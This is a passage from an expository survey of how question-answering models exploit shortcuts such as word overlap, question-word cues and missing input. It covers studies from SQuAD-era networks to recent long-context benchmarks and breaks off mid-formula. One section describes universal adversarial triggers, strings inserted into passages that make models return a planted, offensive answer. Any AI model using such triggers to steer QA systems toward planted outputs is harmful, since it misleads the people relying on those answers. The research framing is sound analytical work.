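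*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the help that word overlap gives a model. Each needle is a fact about a character, placed in a haystack of shuffled book extracts, and the question shares almost no words with it. In an invented example, the needle might say that Tomas lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask which character has been to Paris. The model has to connect the tower with the city. A harder version could ask who has been to France, which takes one more step.

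The published study tested 13 models with claimed context lengths of at least 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 scored less than half their base score, which is their accuracy on texts of up to 1,000 tokens. The table shows results for five of the models, taken from the dataset's page, Adobe Research's *NoLiMa*.

| Accuracy (%) | Base | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
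|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.6 | 14.2 |

The base scores show that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 can connect a landmark with its city, because they do so almost every time in a short text. Length alone could still cause the failures in long texts, so the dataset includes a set of direct questions that keep the long text but restore the literal match. In the illustration, a direct question would ask who lives beside the Eiffel Tower. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that the long texts are so difficult because the literal matches are missing. They attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a language model computes how relevant each earlier word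 is to the current one. Identical words give it a strong signal, while a looser association is harder to pick out among thousands of irrelevant words.

Reasoning before answering helps but does not solve the problem. On the ten hardest pairs of question and needle, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 99.9% on short texts but 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, Llama 3.3 scored 8.9% when it answered directly and 10.1% when prompted to reason first. Modarressi and colleagues chose these pairs because earlier models had failed on them, so the task as a whole is easier than these scores suggest.

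Later results suggest that large models have improved while small ones remain weak. The benchmark's makers later tested GPT-4.1, which scored 79.8% at 32,000 tokens on the full set and 64.7% at 128,000. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores at 32,000 tokens for two small open models, 17.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0% for Qwen3-4B. On another question-answering task of the same length, they scored 77.0% and 75.4%. The paper's method, which adjusts how a model represents word positions according to the question, raised their NoLiMa scores to 29.1% and 8.3%. None of these figures covers the largest models of 2026, and GPT-4.1 is a poor guide to their performance.

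Whether an answer is right doesn't show whether the model found the needle. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore adapts NoLiMa so that a model must also cite the sentence that supports its answer, in texts of 10,000 to a million characters. Some versions add a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, which makes it harder to answer without the text. As its title indicates, the paper attributes the failures to difficulty finding the evidence. On this view, a model that fails at 32,000 tokens has trouble searching without keywords, which is a narrower limitation than being unable to understand the sentence.

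### When shared words are good evidence

Search engines rely on shared words because, in a large collection, a page that mentions the Marn bridge is far more likely than a random page to answer a question about it. A shared word is less useful the more places it appears. Within an article about the bridge, "Marn" and "bridge" occur throughout, so they don't help locate the answer. This is why FastQA's weighted feature discounts words that the passage repeats.

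Overlap is also better evidence of topic than of an answer. In the edited Marn passage, the approach road misleads the mechanical reader because roads open to traffic just as bridges do. A passage may also contain no answer, yet some sentence in it will still match the question best. Bandel and colleagues tested this by having crowdworkers reword SQuAD 2.0 questions until they shared many words with the passage. The passages contain answers to only about half of the roughly 365 resulting questions. According to one passage, General Motors' cars reflected the oil crisis by 1977, and Chrysler stopped making full-sized sedans a few years later. The question "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?" mixes these two facts and has no answer in the passage.

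The models had to decide whether each question was answerable. The smaller version of ELECTRA, a pre-trained encoder like BERT, was right on 90.8% of the answerable questions but only 53.7% of the unanswerable ones, so it often treated overlap as a sign that an answer was present. The larger version was right on 89.5% and 71.4%, a gap of 18 points instead of 37. Bandel and colleagues found the same tendency in other language tasks, and in some of them, reliance on overlap also faded as training went on.

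Near-identical names are harder because a wrong record matches the question almost as well as the right one. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemma with four kinds of irrelevant material, including records with such names. Accuracy tended to be lower where names overlapped more, but a correlation across four conditions is very weak evidence, and GPT-4.1's drop of about three points could be chance. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record in every condition, so its mistakes came from taking the wrong answer from the right record.

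## Answer-type cues from the question word

Word overlap can lead a model to the right sentence, but the model still has to choose which words in it to return. The question word narrows that choice by suggesting the type of answer, a hint researchers call the answer-type cue. "Who" usually calls for a person or group, "when" for a date, "where" for a place and "how many" for a number, and most phrases in a passage are none of these.

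### From question word to candidate

The passage names only one person, so a system that received just "Who?" instead of "Who designed the Marn bridge?" could still answer "Anna Keller". But shortening "When did the Marn bridge open to traffic?" to "When?" leaves two candidates, 1931 and 1936, so a system guessing from the answer type alone would be right half the time.

The strength of the cue depends on the question word. *IG2* (2024), a paper on explaining the predictions of neural networks, observes that "where" and "who" are strongly associated with one type of answer, while "how" is ambiguous until another word follows it. "What" is usually a weak cue too. For example, the answer to SQuAD's question "What causes precipitation to fall?" could be almost any noun.

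A neural network can learn which answer type goes with each question word without a built-in list. For example, it can link "who" to names because most "who" questions in the training data have names as answers, and names have similar word vectors. It can learn accidental links in the same way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trained a network to classify questions by the type of answer they require, and found that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

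The mechanical reader can answer a question using only this cue and word overlap. It uses the expected answer type to narrow the passage to a few candidates, then uses overlap to choose one.

### A procedure inferred from six systems

Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, inferred a procedure of this kind from the outputs of six SQuAD systems (single-model and ensemble versions of BiDAF, ReasoNet and FusionNet). They called a question easy if all six systems gave an exact match, and hard if none gave an answer that even partly matched a reference answer. Of the 10,570 development questions, 55.6% were easy and 4.1% were hard.

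They then tested possible explanations by checking how well a simple classifier could predict a question's difficulty from each one. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random question from the target group above a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Feature | AUC, easy against the rest | AUC, hard against the rest |
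|---|---|---|
| Readability of the text (several measures) | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Number of question words near the answer | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Whether the answer is a named entity | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Number of candidates of the answer's type | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Overlap and type features combined | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Readability was almost useless as a predictor. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, later found much the same when they collected new multiple-choice questions on texts from seven sources. The overlap and type features did better, and from them Rondeau and Hazen derived four steps:

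1. Work out from the question which types of answer are acceptable.
2. Find the phrases of those types in the passage.
3. Rank the phrases by how many question words are near them and how close those words are.
4. Return the top phrase.

One of their examples is the question "When will Roman numerals be used again to denote the Super Bowl number?" According to the passage, the numerals will return for Super Bowl LI, so the correct answer is "Super Bowl LI" rather than a date. All six systems answered with the only date in the passage, 4 June 2014, when the league announced the change.

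Named entities, such as people, places and dates, were the answers to 41% of the questions. Of these questions, 72.1% were easy for the systems, compared with 44.4% of the others. Some of this gap may come from clear answer boundaries rather than type matching. Six systems can agree exactly on a name or date, but they may begin or end a longer phrase in different places. This would explain why having a named entity as the answer helps to predict easy questions but hardly helps to predict hard ones, where partial matches count. However, among the questions with named-entity answers, the share of easy ones fell as the number of entities of the same type in the passage rose, which boundaries cannot so easily explain.

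Rondeau and Hazen doubt that the systems follow the four steps literally, and an AUC of 0.71 leaves much of the difficulty unexplained. Their evidence is still valuable because the systems received whole, unaltered questions, and it is consistent with the wrong answers that Weissenborn and colleagues found in FastQA.

### Keeping only the first words

A more direct test is to remove most of the question. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) did this on 12 datasets. They trained BiDAF on the extractive and free-form datasets and the Gated-Attention Reader on the multiple-choice ones, then gave the models the full passage but only the first one, two or four words of each test question.

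In one SQuAD example, the passage says that hackers attacked Sony Pictures in November 2014, and the question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" BiDAF gave the correct date both for the full question and for "When" alone, since the passage contains no other date.

The scores below are F1 for the first five datasets, ROUGE-L for MS MARCO and NarrativeQA, and accuracy for the rest. Guessing would score 50% on MCScript and 25% on the other multiple-choice datasets.

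| Dataset | Material | Full question | First 4 words | First 2 | First word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Wikipedia paragraphs | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| AddSent | SQuAD with distractor sentences | 50.4 | 29.7 | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| NewsQA | news articles | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| TriviaQA | quiz questions, Wikipedia | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| QAngaroo | linked facts, Wikipedia | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
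| MS MARCO | search queries, web pages | 36.4 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| NarrativeQA | plot summaries | 43.7 | 25.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| MCTest | stories | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| RACE | English examinations | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| MCScript | stories about everyday events | 75.5 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 70.9 |
| ARC Easy | science examinations | 43.9 | 38.8 | 37.0 | 35.3 |
| ARC Challenge | science examinations | 30.1 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 28.6 |

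When given only the first word of each question, BiDAF keeps about a fifth of its score on SQuAD, so the answer-type cue alone solves few of these questions. On NewsQA, it keeps 42%. Rondeau and Hazen recommend NewsQA because its question writers had not read the full article, but that precaution evidently does not remove the cue. NewsQA's questions are also shorter, averaging eight words to SQuAD's twelve, so cutting them to one word removes less.

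The first word of a question can indicate more than the type of answer. QAngaroo's questions are database entries such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", where the first item is the property to look for. Ho and colleagues give a SQuAD question that begins "Finding what helps to determine", and its answer is "the key bed". The passage contains the phrase "Finding the key bed", so the question's first word also overlaps with the text next to the answer.

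Answer type also explains little on the multiple-choice datasets, because the options for a question are usually all of the right type. The Gated-Attention Reader still scores well above chance on RACE when given only one word of the question, and on MCTest it does no better with the full question than with one word. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that the wrong options appear less often in the passage than the right one, so the model could choose an answer largely without using the question.

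Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, repeated the first-word test with BERT on five datasets. F1 fell from 75.6 to 22.8 on SQuAD 2.0, but only from 73.5 to 50.3 on Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches. They also tested a rule that returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". The rule scored 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0. All five datasets included unanswerable questions, for which abstaining earns full marks, so these scores do not measure type matching alone.

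### Easy and hard questions

Sugawara and colleagues also tested how well word overlap points to the answer. For each question, they found the passage sentence that shared the most words with it, after reducing words to their stems and ignoring function words. In SQuAD, this sentence contained the answer to 76.3% of the questions. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the others. On RACE, accuracy was lower when the most similar sentence contained the answer (40.8%) than when it did not (43.3%).

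They then combined the two tests, calling a question hard if the model scored zero when given only its first two words and if the answer was outside the sentence most similar to the question, and easy otherwise. The table gives the results for each dataset. Its easy scores are calculated from the overall and hard scores, since the overall score is the average of the easy and hard scores weighted by the number of questions. For SQuAD, 77.2 = 0.843 × *E* + 0.157 × 45.2, so the easy score *E* is about 83.

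| Dataset | Answer in most similar sentence (%) | Easy questions (%) | Score on easy | Score on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 83 | 45.2 |
| AddSent | 65.7 | 74.6 | 60 | 23.4 |
| NewsQA | 46.3 | 70.0 | 63 | 40.9 |
| TriviaQA | 20.5 | 40.2 | 74 | 32.5 |
| QAngaroo | 4.2 | 63.1 | 77 | 2.6 |
| MS MARCO | 18.6 | 87.5 | 39 | 15.4 |
| NarrativeQA | 52.6 | 71.8 | 45 | 39.6 |
| MCTest | 33.5 | 37.6 | 84 | 4.3 |
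| RACE | 23.2 | 41.2 | 70 | 23.5 |
| MCScript | 17.7 | 72.9 | 93 | 28.7 |
| ARC Easy | 48.7 | 46.1 | 71 | 20.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 34.8 | 33.6 | 59 | 15.6 |

The published shares for the two ARC datasets can only be approximate. Every question with its answer in the most similar sentence is easy by definition, but the table shows slightly fewer easy questions than questions of that kind.

The selection method exaggerates the large gaps between easy and hard questions. Questions were classed as hard partly because the same model had already answered them wrongly when given only two words of the question. On MCTest it scores 4.3% on the hard questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it mostly repeats its earlier wrong answers when it receives the full question. Questions it first guessed correctly were likewise classed as easy. The MCTest gap is therefore good evidence that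 this model makes little use of the question, but not that the hard questions are difficult.

Sugawara and colleagues labelled 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset by hand, without knowing which were which, to see whether the two groups differed. Among the valid SQuAD questions, 59% of the easy ones needed only word matching, compared with 22% of the hard ones. Background knowledge was needed for 23% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones. Ten of the 12 datasets showed this pattern. Only seven of the 30 easy SQuAD questions had a single plausible candidate answer, which again suggests that answer type is usually not enough to find the answer without word overlap.

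### Measuring the influence of each word

These tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Two 2018 studies examined its internal workings to estimate how much each question word contributes to the answer.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used integrated gradients, the method introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues. It compares the real question with a blank one and assigns each part of the input a share of the difference:

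*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *F* is the probability of the model's answer, *x* contains the vectors of the question's words, and *x*′ contains those of the blank question. As α goes from 0 to 1, the blank question turns into the real one, and the integral adds up the effect of each input *x*ᵢ along the way. The shares sum to the total change in probability. For example, if a model gives the answer 1936 a probability of 0.3 with a blank question and 0.9 with the full one, the words' shares sum to 0.6.

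"Did the Model Understand the Question?" (Mudrakarta et al., 2018) reports that one model for answering questions about images kept more than half its accuracy when every word except "color" was deleted from all the questions. The paper also examines a network for answering questions about passages, which had an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD. The test used 1,000 questions that the network had answered correctly and added one of Jia and Liang's distractor sentences to each passage. These sentences resemble the question but do not answer it, and 508 of them led the network to a wrong answer. Distractors that lacked a question noun or adjective with high attribution, a calculated measure of a word's influence on the answer, failed to mislead the network 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. For example, when the question was where Victoria ranks in Australia, a sentence about a ranking in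 New Zealand did not mislead the network, but a version that mentioned Australia did. This network therefore used words beyond the question word, and attribution helped to predict which ones.

Part of the apparent influence of question words may come from the attribution method. In question-classification tests, *IG2* reports that ordinary integrated gradients attribute a large share of the prediction to every question word, including the ambiguous "how", while its own variant attributes less to "how".

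In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from questions. They defined a word's importance as the fall in the model's confidence when that word is removed. Their procedure, input reduction, removes one of the least important words, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats while the model's answer stays exactly the same. It tries several orders of deletion to find the shortest question that still produces that answer.

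One SQuAD passage says that John Jacob Astor IV gave Nikola Tesla money to develop a lighting system, and that Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Feng and colleagues reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". DrQA, a neural network that selects a span of the passage as its answer, still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 words. Crowdworkers scored an F1 of 80.6 on a sample of 200 original questions but only 31.7 on the reduced versions.

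This is weak evidence for type matching, because "did" doesn't indicate the type of answer. If the model relied mainly on the question word, the reduction should have kept "what". The result shows that the model can reach its answer with almost none of the question, perhaps because some phrases in a passage look like typical SQuAD answers.

### Planting an answer of the right type

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, changed the passages but not the questions. They looked for one short string of words that would make a model give a chosen wrong answer to any question of a certain kind. The string contained the wrong answer, and a search program repeatedly replaced the words around it with ones that made the model more likely to select that answer. They then put the finished string at the start of every passage.

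For "why" questions, the planted answer was an offensive phrase that never occurs in SQuAD. BiDAF returned it for 31.6% of the 155 "why" questions in the development set. When Wallace and colleagues tried the same string on a version of BiDAF with better word vectors, it worked on 49.7% of these questions, and a shortened string worked on 72.9%. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, the success rate on BiDAF was between 44% and 48%. Replacing the planted answer with another of the same type, without changing the words around it, made little difference to the "when" and "where" rates, but lowered the "who" rate to 40.8% and raised the "why" rate to 44.5%.

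The answer to a "why" question is not a named entity, so a model needs other signs that a phrase gives a reason. In SQuAD, "because" is the word most strongly associated with the text just before such answers, and the attack string contained it. But strings built only from strongly associated words did little better than inserting the answer by itself, so the attack does not depend only on "because".

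When Wallace and colleagues also cut each question to its question word, BiDAF chose the planted answer for every "who", "when" and "where" question and for 96% of the "why" questions. Given whole questions, it avoided the planted answer about half the time, and more often for "why". This suggests that BiDAF does use the rest of the question, but often too little to reject a phrase that merely fits the question word.

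### Is a one-word question a fair test?

The training data contains no questions like "did". A network's behaviour on such input may be weak evidence of how it reads whole questions, and Feng and colleagues partly explain their results this way. Neural networks are often overconfident on input unlike their training data, and image classifiers can give confident labels to pure noise. SQuAD 1.1 models also cannot reject a question, because they must always return a span.

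A further experiment by Feng and colleagues strengthens this objection. They trained DrQA to be uncertain about reduced questions while still training it on normal ones. The average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?" Accuracy on whole questions hardly changed, rising from 77.4 to 78.0. So the way a model handles fragments can change a great deal with little effect on its ordinary score.

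The problem also occurs with nearly complete questions. In another example, the passage says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The procedure first removes "Broncos", the only word that identifies the team, and DrQA still answers Stanford with nearly unchanged confidence. The question is missing only one word, so unfamiliar input is a less convincing explanation here than it is for fragments.

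The objection also matters less for accuracy than for confidence. If a model answers correctly when given only the passage and the word "When", those were enough to find the answer, however strange the input. The question can therefore be answered by a shortcut, but evidence that models actually use the type cue has to come from tests on whole questions, such as those by Rondeau and Hazen and by Wallace and colleagues.

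These results all describe models from 2016 to 2020, not the language models of 2025 and 2026. The first-word test would be harder to interpret on a current model, which can reply that "Who?" is incomplete or answer "Anna Keller" as a sensible guess about what the user wants. A fairer test would ask the whole question about a passage that contains several entities of the type it asks for. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese benchmark, includes such passages, with questions that language experts wrote to share many words with the text around a wrong entity. Its makers kept only questions that at least one of their test models got wrong, so scores on this set are lower than they would be on a random sample of such questions.

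## Answering with part of the input missing

In partial-input tests, researchers withhold part of the input from the model. Some tests keep the whole passage but cut the question down to a word such as "When?" or remove it entirely, while others withhold the passage. If a model answers a question correctly without the passage, that question does not measure how well the model reads the passage.

A reader needs the passage to know when the fictional Marn bridge opened, but many people can answer "What causes precipitation to fall?" without it. A model can also guess on a multiple-choice test, so any estimate of how many questions it can solve has to account for guessing. Suppose a model answers 41% of four-option questions correctly without the passage. If it can solve a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random, then *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*) = 0.41, so *k* is about 0.21, or about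 a fifth of the questions.

### Withholding the question or the passage

Until 2018, many benchmarks were published with no figure for how well a model does without the question or the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured this on five of them. For the question-only test, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. For the passage-only test, they kept each passage and its answer but replaced the question with a random one. They then trained existing networks on the altered data.

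The Children's Book Test gives 20 consecutive sentences from a book, blanks out one word in the next sentence and offers ten candidates for the missing word. Who-did-What removes a person's name from the first sentence of a news article and supplies a second article on the same events, along with an average of 3.5 candidate names. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
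|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

For verbs and prepositions, the network did slightly better without the story, which is not very surprising because the grammar of a sentence often settles which preposition is missing. It is odder that a network that never saw the real question scored 52.2% on Who-did-What, where guessing would score roughly 30%. The benchmark's makers had already removed questions that simple rules could answer, such as always choosing the most frequent name. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the network had memorised facts about particular people, which the numbered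 markers in the CNN data prevent. They did not test this directly, and *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, points out that a high partial-input score does not reveal what the cue is.

The fifth benchmark, bAbI, consists of 20 tasks that a program generates from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Networks given only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of the tasks. On one task, a network given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for a network given the full input.

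Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed. The question-only score of 4.0 is weaker support for this than it looks, because the network had to pick a span from jumbled text containing the answers to all the questions on a passage, and it had little general knowledge to help it choose. A language model that can write its own answer would easily answer "What causes precipitation to fall?" with "gravity".

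BERT does well on several multiple-choice benchmarks without the passage. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) trained the larger version of BERT on complete inputs, then tested it without the passage, or without both the passage and the question.

| Accuracy (%) | Guessing | Full input | No passage | Options only |
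|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 25 | 68.8 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 25 | 52.7 | 40.3 | 29.9 |
| MCTest | 25 | 87.8 | 32.5 | 35.3 |
| MultiRC | 50 | 78.0 | 61.7 | 57.2 |
| SWAG | 25 | 85.4 | 71.7 | 62.1 |

The calculation above uses the 41.0% for RACE, so BERT could solve about a fifth of RACE's questions without the text. On MCTest, by contrast, BERT needs the stories but still scores 61.6% without the questions.

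In SWAG, a model must choose which of four sentences best continues a given one. The options were written by a language model trained on a collection of books that was also in BERT's pre-training data, and Sugawara and colleagues suspect that this overlap leaked information to BERT. When they tested BERT without the opening sentence, it scored 71.7% if trained on complete inputs and 74.9% if trained without that sentence. Testing only a model trained on complete inputs can therefore understate how well the remaining input predicts the answer.

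### Removing one kind of information

The main experiment in the same study removed less information at a time. Sugawara and colleagues listed 12 skills that reading might require and, for each skill, a way to delete the information it depends on. If BERT answered a question correctly both before and after the deletion, they concluded that the question does not require the skill. Failures after the deletion, however many, do not show that the question requires the skill, because a different model might still answer correctly without the deleted information.

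The table gives F1 for SQuAD, accuracy for RACE and the average relative change over all ten datasets in the study.

| What BERT received | SQuAD 1.1 | RACE | Average change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 91.5 | 68.8 | – |
| Question reduced to its question word | 15.2 | 56.7 | −46.8 |
| Passage without content words | 17.4 | 43.2 | −48.6 |
| Passage without function words | 80.7 | 62.0 | −10.8 |
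| Codes in place of all words | 61.2 | 26.1 | −52.6 |
| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 68.5 | 52.1 | −30.4 |
| All passage words shuffled | 35.9 | 51.7 | −38.4 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 59.7 | −21.5 |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 66.8 | −4.6 |
| Random numbers in place of real ones | 89.5 | 67.8 | −2.8 |
| No logical words ("not", "every", "if") | 91.0 | 67.7 | −1.3 |
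| No pronouns | 91.2 | 68.3 | −0.9 |
| No causal words ("because", "therefore") | 91.2 | 68.2 | −0.4 |

One test replaced each word with a code such as "@noun27", which gives the word's part of speech and a number that stays the same throughout a passage and its question. The codes show which words recur and their parts of speech, but not what they mean. BERT, trained on text in this form, still scored 61.2 on SQuAD. It scored close to chance on RACE, where the options need not repeat the passage's wording.

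The first row of deletions also shows a limit to how much the answer-type cue helped. BERT scored 15.2 on SQuAD with only the question word, such as "when" or "who", and 12.0 with no question, so it could get most of that score from the passage alone.

The small changes in the last rows show only that few questions depend on a negation, a pronoun or a "because". For example, removing "not" from a passage would not change a model's answer to a question about when a bridge opened, even if the model used every word in the passage.

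Shuffling is harder to interpret. The procedure keeps the answer intact by cutting the text into pieces of the answer's length, so a four-word answer leaves the rest of the passage in runs of four words too. People can also make sense of a jumbled sentence. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions per dataset that BERT had answered correctly and judged whether a person could still find a reason for the answer. With words shuffled inside sentences, they judged this possible for 70% of the SQuAD questions and 75% of the RACE questions. BERT's scores on these questions were 70.5% and 85%.

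When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the whole passage, a person could justify the answer to only 30% of the RACE questions, while BERT got 75% right. One passage was about a teacher who begins class by calling up his pupils individually for praise and a high-five. From the jumbled text, BERT chose the correct option, "He praises his students one by one". Sugawara and colleagues conjecture that patterns in the options and their relation to the passage may explain BERT's score. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because BERT got credit for lucky guesses. A person who guessed whenever the text didn't justify an answer would have scored nearly 50%.

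### Questions meant to need two paragraphs

Some benchmarks contain multi-hop questions, which are meant to require combining facts from different places. The best known is HotpotQA, for which crowdworkers wrote questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In its standard form, the model receives the two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that cannot combine paragraphs. It runs BERT on each paragraph separately to get a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model reached an F1 of 67.1 on the validation set, while the best leaderboard system at the time had 69.8 on the test set.

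One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve was meant to protect. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that bonobos were once called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing which animal the reserve protects.

People can do this too. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 questions with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without one of the two that the question was supposed to need. Min and colleagues then examined 100 questions of this kind, which they call bridge questions because something mentioned in both paragraphs links them:

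- 27 needed both paragraphs.
- 35 had irrelevant paragraphs that were too weak, usually because only one paragraph mentioned something of the right type.
- 26 contained more clues than necessary. For example, one question describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures at length, but the company had only one founder.
- 8 were ordinary questions that a single sentence answers.
- 4 had a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

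The second group depends on an answer-type cue more specific than "who" or "when". Cutting each question to five words, starting with the question word, lowered the model's F1 only from 67.1 to 52.1. HotpotQA also has comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first. The model scored near chance on those that needed both paragraphs.

Min and colleagues tested whether more misleading irrelevant paragraphs would make the questions harder to answer in one step. From 50 candidates per question, they chose the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell to 46.8, then recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it on similar paragraphs. Most of the fall had therefore come from testing the model on a kind of paragraph it had not been trained on, and the questions remained largely answerable in one step.

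Later builders of multi-hop datasets changed how they wrote questions. For *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) joined two to four single-step questions so that each step relies on the answer to an earlier one. They filtered the results strictly and added unanswerable counterparts in a second version. A single-step model scored 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier datasets. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Compositional Self-Improvement* evaluated models on its 2,417 answerable development questions, nearly half of which need three or four steps.

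### When a language model already knows the answer

A network trained only on SQuAD had few ways to answer without the passage, but a current language model may have learned the fact from other text, memorised the benchmark item, or picked up a cue in the options. Knowledge can be enough even on real examinations. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) gives the example of a question about a charity, where "sick children" is the obvious choice without the text. *Readability Research* (2021) notes that one remedy for human readers is to drop the questions that pilot participants can answer without the passage.

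In *SCOP*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied the same remedy with language models as the pilot participants. They wanted questions that test whether a model finds the right supporting sentences, and drew them from SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA, MCTest, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and RACE. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o had to respond without the document. For questions with span answers, the researchers combined the question and its correct answer into a yes-or-no question, so the Marn question would become "Did the Marn bridge open to traffic in 1936?" They kept an item only if both models answered no. For multiple-choice questions, they turned each option into a statement, asked the models to pick the most sensible one and kept the item only if both chose wrongly.

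Filtering reportedly removed 33,827 of 37,023 items, or 91%. This does not show that language models know the answers to nine-tenths of the questions in these benchmarks.

Xiao and colleagues started with 37,023 questions, which were only part of the six datasets (for MuSiQue, the 2,417 development questions), and kept the 3,196 that passed every stage of selection. The 33,827 discarded questions include some that neither model could answer without the document, because other rules also removed questions, for instance those that didn't fit the intended type or needed arithmetic.

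The filter also removes many questions by chance. If both models answered yes or no at random and independently, only a quarter of the span questions would survive. A model biased toward yes would remove even more. With four options, 56% (0.75²) would survive two models guessing at random. A strict filter makes sense for a clean test set, but the share it discards is a poor estimate of how many questions the models could answer without guessing. The share does vary by dataset, and the filter kept 21% of MuSiQue, compared with 6% to 10% of the others.

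A pilot experiment suggests that prior knowledge mattered less for Xiao and colleagues' intended task, since knowing an answer did not help much in finding the evidence for it. Llama 3.1 70B identified the supporting sentences for 62.8% of the HotpotQA questions it could answer unaided and 62.6% of the rest. On RACE the figures were 49.2% and 46.1%.

On the filtered questions, a model sometimes gave the right answer but the wrong supporting sentences. GPT-4o did this on 2% of the questions that need one supporting sentence and 18% of those that need several. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shortcuts, but some of these cases may reflect their marking, which required the model to name exactly the expected set of sentences.

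### Removing the nouns

The most recent study to separate memorised items from other cues, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), examined natural language inference, which pairs a premise with a hypothesis rather than a passage with a question. Its results therefore apply to reading comprehension only by analogy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models and several fine-tuned encoders on MNLI, a crowdsourced dataset with cues like those in SNLI, and ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

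Their main alteration deletes all words of one class, such as nouns, from both sentences. If the Marn passage's first sentence lost its nouns, it would read "The was designed by". To compare models with different starting scores, they calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

*R* = 100 × (*s*_altered − *c*) / (*s*_original − *c*)

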